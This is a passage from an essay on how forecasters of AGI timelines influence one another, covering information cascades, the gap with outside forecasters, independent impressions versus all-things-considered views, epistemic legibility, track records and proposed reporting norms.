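Forecasters who changed their minds in this period could have been responding to new evidence about what AI can do. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that its Fable 5.2 model had scored 41.3 percent. The first result gave people a reason to doubt that AI would soon replace remote workers, and the second gave them a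 reason to reconsider, even if they didn't know what their friends thought. However, the index cannot explain why people had adopted short timelines before October 2025, and a good score on freelance projects does not show how long the remaining work will take to automate.

### Why does a gap remain?

Outsiders also shifted toward shorter timelines, but according to the available figures, most still expect much slower progress than the community does. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a panel of experts. On average they gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. They gave 28 percent to a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

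The largest gap is with the superforecasters. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a survey from the end of the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and the tournament's experts gave it 16 percent. When the analysts put the same people's answers to narrower questions into an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive, the chance by 2070 rose to 53 percent for the superforecasters and 65 percent for the experts. The participants may have had good reasons to distrust the model. They may also have found its conclusion too strange to accept, which is the kind of bias Kokotajlo described. Either way, outsiders' forecasts are not a neutral standard for measuring the community's error.

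| Who, and when they answered | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2017 | AGI | Middle of the medians: 2034 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Transformative AI | 3.75% by 2070 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 50% by 2047 |
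| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2025 | Rapid-progress scenario | 23% by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |

Forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times and use different definitions of AGI. For example, AI could match top experts at cognitive tasks well before machines can do every physical job more cheaply than people. A fair comparison would require asking everyone the same question in the same month.

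People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to join a community that worries about it, and people who come to doubt that it is near have more reason to leave. This selection would give the community shorter timelines than the rest of the world even if members had never influenced one another, so a gap between the two would not prove that they had.

### Do people talk about early dates more than they believe in them?

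In 2025 a LessWrong member suggested that people worried about AI should relax if the world still looked normal in 2028. Another member objected that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The first member, who had heard almost exclusively about AGI arriving in the next few years, replied, "I honestly didn't know that." If a regular participant could misjudge the community's beliefs by this much, newcomers and journalists probably do too.

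Early dates may get more attention because they matter more for decisions. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance of AGI within five years, and that preparing now would be worth four times as much if AGI arrives that soon as it would be if AGI arrives later. The early case gets a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the later case gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the planner should give half of their attention to the early case. A listener who treats that share of attention as a probability will think the planner puts the chance of AGI within five years at 50 percent.

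Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, argued in 2026 that emphasis of this kind explains a substantial part of the disagreement about timelines. People worried about AI say it could transform the world within a few years, while more cautious people say it will probably take ten or twenty. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent range of three to a hundred years. He recommends "broad timelines" instead of short or long ones. Even Kokotajlo's distribution is broad. It peaks in 2028, but he puts the chance that AI will match top experts by then at only 27 percent, and his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to after 2050.

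*AI 2027* shows that a published date can differ from its authors' medians. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Lifland explained that changing the nearly finished draft to match would have taken a lot of work. He may also have given some weight to warning people that things could get strange very soon. A commenter compared the scenario to a project that should take four months if every step goes to plan, but for which a sensible manager would allow six. Readers who took the title as the authors' best guess were one to four years too early.

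This explanation has limits, because some people do expect AGI very soon. When someone asked whether the short timeline in *AI 2027* was an honest forecast, Kokotajlo said that he had believed it. One person who replied to Ord argued that most people should concentrate on early scenarios because fewer people are working on them now, they are more dangerous, and a world like the present is easier to plan for. But the same person also put a 25 percent chance on AI fully automating AI research within two and a half years, which is a strong belief in early dates even before giving them extra weight for their importance.

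Another participant in the 2025 discussion doubted that early forecasts became popular for strategic reasons. This person argued that frightening predictions spread because they are frightening, and that it would be a coincidence if they got the right amount of extra attention as a result. On this view, people who want to emphasize early dates for strategic reasons should first correct for that bias and then decide how much weight to add. This seems right, and it means that decision relevance can justify some emphasis on early dates without justifying the amount they actually get.

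Funding can exaggerate agreement in a similar way. TsviBT points out that if every funder believes AGI will probably come within ten years and pays only for the top few projects on their list, projects that need thirty years may get nothing. An outsider looking at the grants would think nobody took later dates seriously, even if every funder gave them a substantial probability.

### Would an early AGI vindicate the forecasters?

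Even if AGI arrives soon, people who correctly predicted short timelines could have got their dates from one another. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, a cascade reaches the right answer four times in five, while a majority vote among a hundred people with independent signals does so more than 999 times in a thousand. Learning that the group was right would therefore raise the odds that its members judged independently by a factor of only about 1.25, while learning that it was wrong would raise the odds of a cascade by a factor of at least 200.

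Real forecasters are less independent than this, because they can all misread the same benchmarks in the same way. A wrong forecast would therefore be weaker evidence of a cascade than the factor of 200 suggests. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy. Even if the organization's predicted dates prove much too late, its staff may have made an honest mistake about evidence that was hard to interpret, as Alexander thinks Cotra did.

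## How can people report their views so that agreement is not counted twice?

Listeners can avoid double counting if speakers say how much of their view comes from other people. The idea is older than LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Independent impression*, a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person held before considering everyone else's, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". Michael Aird later based a set of discussion rules on the term in *Independent impressions* (2021).

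### Two views instead of one

Aird defines a person's independent impression as what they would believe if they ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy those people seem. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on the mere fact that they hold a view. Someone who finds the argument in Cotra's report convincing changes their independent impression, whereas moving towards her date because she seems careful changes only their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's beliefs.

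Aird tries to keep track of both his independent impression and his all-things-considered view, and to say which one he is reporting. He also tries to share his independent impression even when experts disagree with it, but he makes decisions based on his all-things-considered view. For example, he finds it plausible that humanity is more likely to end up in a permanent dystopia than to go extinct. Few people who have studied such risks agree, so he gives the idea less weight when he chooses what to work on. He still mentions it, because a community whose members keep such thoughts to themselves may become too certain and too uniform.

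One commenter thought people should often act on their independent impressions too, because if everyone acts on a similar blended view, they may all plan for the most popular scenario. Aird replied that a community can deliberately divide its efforts among scenarios, and that people's skills matter as well. Alice may be far better suited to the project Bob considers important than to her own favorite. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gives an example that favors the commenter in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022). He imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who gives each a 10 percent chance of being right will get more done by picking one and fully adopting that person's approach. This is a reason to commit to a project, but it doesn't apply to estimates of when AGI will arrive. A student deciding whether to start a long doctorate gains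 nothing by using her own estimate if it is less accurate than the blended one.

Suppose Erin, a forecaster, tells Dan that her median for AGI is 2032. In a full report, she would say that the evidence she has looked at points to 2036, but that Max, a well-known forecaster, says 2028, and she trusts his judgment as much as her own, so she plans around the midpoint. She would add that she has checked that the benchmark trend Max relies on continued this year, but is taking his word for how much AI will speed up AI research.

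"Median 2032" alone leaves out all of this. From the full report, Dan learns that Erin's own work points to a later date than Max's, that a second person has checked the benchmark trend, and that Erin has not checked the estimate about research. He also learns that her date will move if Max's does, so he will not mistake that change in her date for a reaction to new evidence.

Now suppose that Gina and Fred also say "median 2032", and that both have listened to Max.

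| Person | Independent impression | Weight given to Max | Median they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 2028 | – | 2028 |
| Gina | 2034 | One third | 2032 |
| Erin | 2036 | One half | 2032 |
| Fred | 2040 | Two thirds | 2032 |

If Dan averages the four reported medians, he gets 2031 and unknowingly gives Max 62.5 percent of the weight. If he averages the four independent impressions instead, Max gets 25 percent and the answer is between 2034 and 2035. Averaging medians is crude, but it shows how three people can seem to agree exactly even though their own evidence points to dates six years apart.

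People already use parts of this format. Kokotajlo's 2021 poll collected both kinds of answer. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. In June 2026, after someone had misinterpreted his beliefs, Scott Alexander set them out in *My AI Opinions* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He defined AGI as AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and put the chance of it at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He also gave his basic argument. Someone who heard only "median 2034" would not know that he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at one in four.

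### Saying whom you defer to

Many people have no independent date to report. Clarke wrote some sample wordings for them. In one, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. In another, the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. In a third, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030, but hasn't studied the report enough to know whether they accept all its assumptions. This last wording would have removed an ambiguity in Clarke's survey about who counts as deferring. Clarke also wants listeners to ask people how they arrived at their timelines.

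TsviBT's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) has a longer list of suggestions. The simplest is to say that you might be deferring. You can then speculate about the reasons for your view without having to abandon it if one turns out to be weak.

Naming the source of a view helps listeners weigh it. If two friends tell Bob that AGI is five years away and both name the same researcher, he knows he has heard only one opinion. If he also knows of a serious mistake in that researcher's work, he can discount both reports. TsviBT adds that anyone who adjusts a probability because of other people's opinions should also share the probability they held before.

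TsviBT also suggests that people who defer to someone send critics to that person. Some communities expect people to defend a claim in debate or give it up, which tempts those who are deferring to pretend that they have arguments. TsviBT would let them say that they trust Carol, that she has answered her critics so far, and that anyone who wants to change their mind should debate her. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he applies this to AGI. If people said they expected AGI soon because Alice and Bob did, he could criticize what Alice and Bob had written, instead of "an amorphous unaccountable ooze". This works only if Alice and Bob can answer criticism, which a laboratory employee with secret reasons often can't do.

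### Reasons that other people can check

Even a source who is willing to answer may be hard to argue with. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Epistemic Legibility* (2022) defines its title as how easily a reader can see which claims a conclusion depends on and work out how to check them. She gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700 and attributes it to a particular interpretation of tax records in a particular reference. The figure is almost certainly wrong, since she typed it at random, but a critic could look up the records and explain why. A critic would have nothing to check in the claim "Historically, England was rich", even though it may well be true.

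If someone says they believe AGI is near because of one trend, a skeptic can examine that trend. If they give no reason, the skeptic has to imagine and answer every reason they might have. Van Nostrand describes a case from the COVID-19 pandemic in which health authorities said that the virus could not be "airborne" because its particles were larger than five microns, but did not say where that limit came from. A researcher spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing the limit, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis, a disease that has to get deeper into the lungs than most.

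Cotra published the inputs to her report, so Alexander could trace most of what he considered her error to one number. But people who explain themselves clearly attract more criticism than people who stay vague. Van Nostrand compares this to a tax on legibility, and it gives forecasters a reason to state a date without explaining it.

In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), Jan Kulveit argues that some good judgment cannot be written out as reasons. His example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of it searches through possible moves, and people can follow that search step by step. Another part is a neural network, trained on a huge number of games, that estimates how promising a position is, and nobody can easily explain its estimates. Kulveit thinks human experts work in a similar way, and that their mastery often lies in the part they cannot explain.

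Asking such people for reasons can therefore do harm. They may invent an argument after reaching their conclusion, and refuting it will not address the real basis for their view. Worse, they may give up a sound judgment because they defended it badly. Similarly, a Go grandmaster would play much worse if he chose only the moves he could best justify.

Kulveit suggests that people describe the experience behind an intuition. In his example, someone doubts that a friend will benefit from a productivity system. The doubter can't say exactly why, but has met about a hundred similar people on courses, and similar feelings have proved right more than half the time. A listener can then decide how much to trust the intuition.

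This advice is harder to follow for AGI. A researcher may have seen many predictions about the next year's AI systems succeed or fail, but nobody has seen AGI arrive. Nanda recommends asking how much feedback an expert gets from the world, and is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, who find out whether their proofs work. By that standard, a forecaster's unexplained intuition about next year deserves more trust than their intuition about 2035.

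### Can people keep the two views apart?

Several commenters on Aird's post doubted that people could keep the two views separate for long. Someone who plans a career around other people's dates may come to think of those dates as their own. One commenter suggested that people whose main contribution is sharing opinions should focus on direct evidence and partly ignore what others believe. This would make their opinions more useful to everyone else, though less useful for their own decisions.

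The boundary between impressions and beliefs is unclear. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked which of the two a fact belongs to when one person has just looked it up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so long ago. Nanda found that thinking for himself began with deferring to others and then filling in details. In his more detailed story about why AGI is dangerous, he still took on trust that AGI will arrive and that it will come from deep learning. Speakers can avoid this problem by listing what they checked, as Erin did, without deciding whether the result counts as independent.

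Technical arguments pose a harder problem. A member called Emrik warned under Clarke's post that people can defer while thinking that an argument has persuaded them. Emrik's *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that the best-informed people are often the most strongly selected for believing in their subject. In one survey of philosophers, about 70 percent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 percent of all respondents. The same could happen with AI even if every researcher were honest and rational. People come across different evidence. Those whose evidence makes advanced AI look important are more likely to study it, and they then write most of the detailed arguments.

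A newcomer who carefully checks ten of these arguments still has a one-sided sample. A commenter objected that perfectly rational experts who know one another to be rational would eventually agree, whatever evidence each began with. Emrik answered that the experts would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. The newcomer can at least say who recommended the ten arguments and look for the best replies to them. Two newcomers with the same reading list should expect to agree more often than two who chose their reading separately.

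Status gives people a reason to hide their deference. Nanda had felt that choosing a project because other people endorsed it was "low-status", and the pressure to form his own views almost made him give up on the field. TsviBT thinks people leave out their sources partly because they want to sound smart. He would give the most respect to people who do original work, less to those who admit to deferring, and the least to those who defer and pretend otherwise. Few people are likely to admit to deferring if listeners think less of them for it.

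Deferring openly to others is often sensible, because investigation takes so long. Nanda compares forming a view on whether AGI threatens humanity to doing a PhD. He was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research. He thinks an engineer or research assistant can do good work without such a view.

### Is it enough to admit to deferring?

TsviBT gave an example of his own deference: he had worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. The example led to an argument about how to deal with deference. TsviBT had written that people could keep deferring without all making the same mistake, as long as they said they were deferring. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong member, replied that people planning a career in AI safety could have become experts on the main strategic questions first. Dai thought some of Yudkowsky's mistakes had been obvious at the time,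 including the belief that a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe, and he had argued against them then.

TsviBT answered that each of these questions could take a whole career, especially for someone just starting out. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. He considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker in the field, but said that deferring to Yudkowsky had still done harm. Since people will always defer on many questions, he wanted ways to limit the damage. Dai accepted that he had partly misread the essay, but still wanted to know why so few people had noticed the mistakes.

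Both are right about different parts of the problem. Disclosure helps in the earlier cascade, where Carol has a "late" signal that Dan can use if she mentions it. But if she never looked at the evidence, she has no signal to share. Admitting this stops Dan from counting her as a third witness, but somebody has to do more research before he can know whether Ann and Bob were right.

Ben Garfinkel proposed a more selective remedy in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. His evidence was a list of dramatic predictions:

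- In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he described a small team writing such an AI with little computing power. He thought economic output might then plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week.

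Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first prediction, and that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. The list supports a warning about overconfidence better than it supports an exact ranking of whom to trust. Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not defended its main claim well enough.

One critic replied that track records count against people who break new ground, because their records will be mixed and people who never say anything bold will have no failures to list. Judging people by track record also favors those who report their all-things-considered views, so readers would defer to people who were themselves deferring and ignore those with new ideas. Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker's probabilities do not necessarily deserve unusual weight. If forecasters published both their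 independent impressions and their all-things-considered forecasts, readers could look for new ideas in the first and use the second to judge accuracy.

Records can also mislead when they are short. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a group of scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed the coin once per round and combined the results with the average belief of the members who had predicted best so far. The group ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other, and worse at recognizing which of its members were accurate. Some members had good early records through luck, and everyone else moved towards their beliefs. When the scientists waited for fifty tosses before consulting anyone, the group became much more accurate. Forecasters cannot build a long record of predicting AGI's arrival, so readers have to judge them on predictions that resolve sooner.

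In March 2026 a LessWrong member argued that people should learn the arguments about AGI timelines for themselves. The author had half-seriously considered assigning forecasters to the faces of a die, rolling it and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's timeline. But anyone who wants to "defer to the experts" must already use judgment to choose among Metaculus, Yudkowsky and a typical machine learning professor. Someone who has only copied a date also cannot tell how new evidence should change it. The author did not expect to beat the leading forecasters, but thought that surveys and prediction markets are useful only to the extent that participants form their views independently.

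Nanda is less convinced that everyone needs to do this. He finds it easy to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem longer. He accepts that independent thinking helps the community, but would not spend more than 5 percent of his effort on it for that reason. A group needs only some of its members to investigate, provided the others say whom they are relying on. Those few do work that benefits everyone, and TsviBT lists how to reward them as an open problem.

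No experiment has shown that any of these reporting norms makes a community's AGI forecasts more accurate. Huang's simulation comes closest, but its scientists hear only one another's blended beliefs, not the tosses behind them, so it cannot show what would happen if they reported both. A commenter on Clarke's post proposed asking people for a probability, showing them somebody else's, and asking again. Under a simple model, people should multiply the two sets of odds, so someone at 25 percent who hears 67 percent should move to 40 percent. Researchers could vary whether the second opinion came from an expert, a professor in another field or a layperson to see whose opinions people overweight. They could test the norms themselves by giving some listeners only medians and others full reports like Erin's, on questions with known answers, and comparing the listeners' errors.
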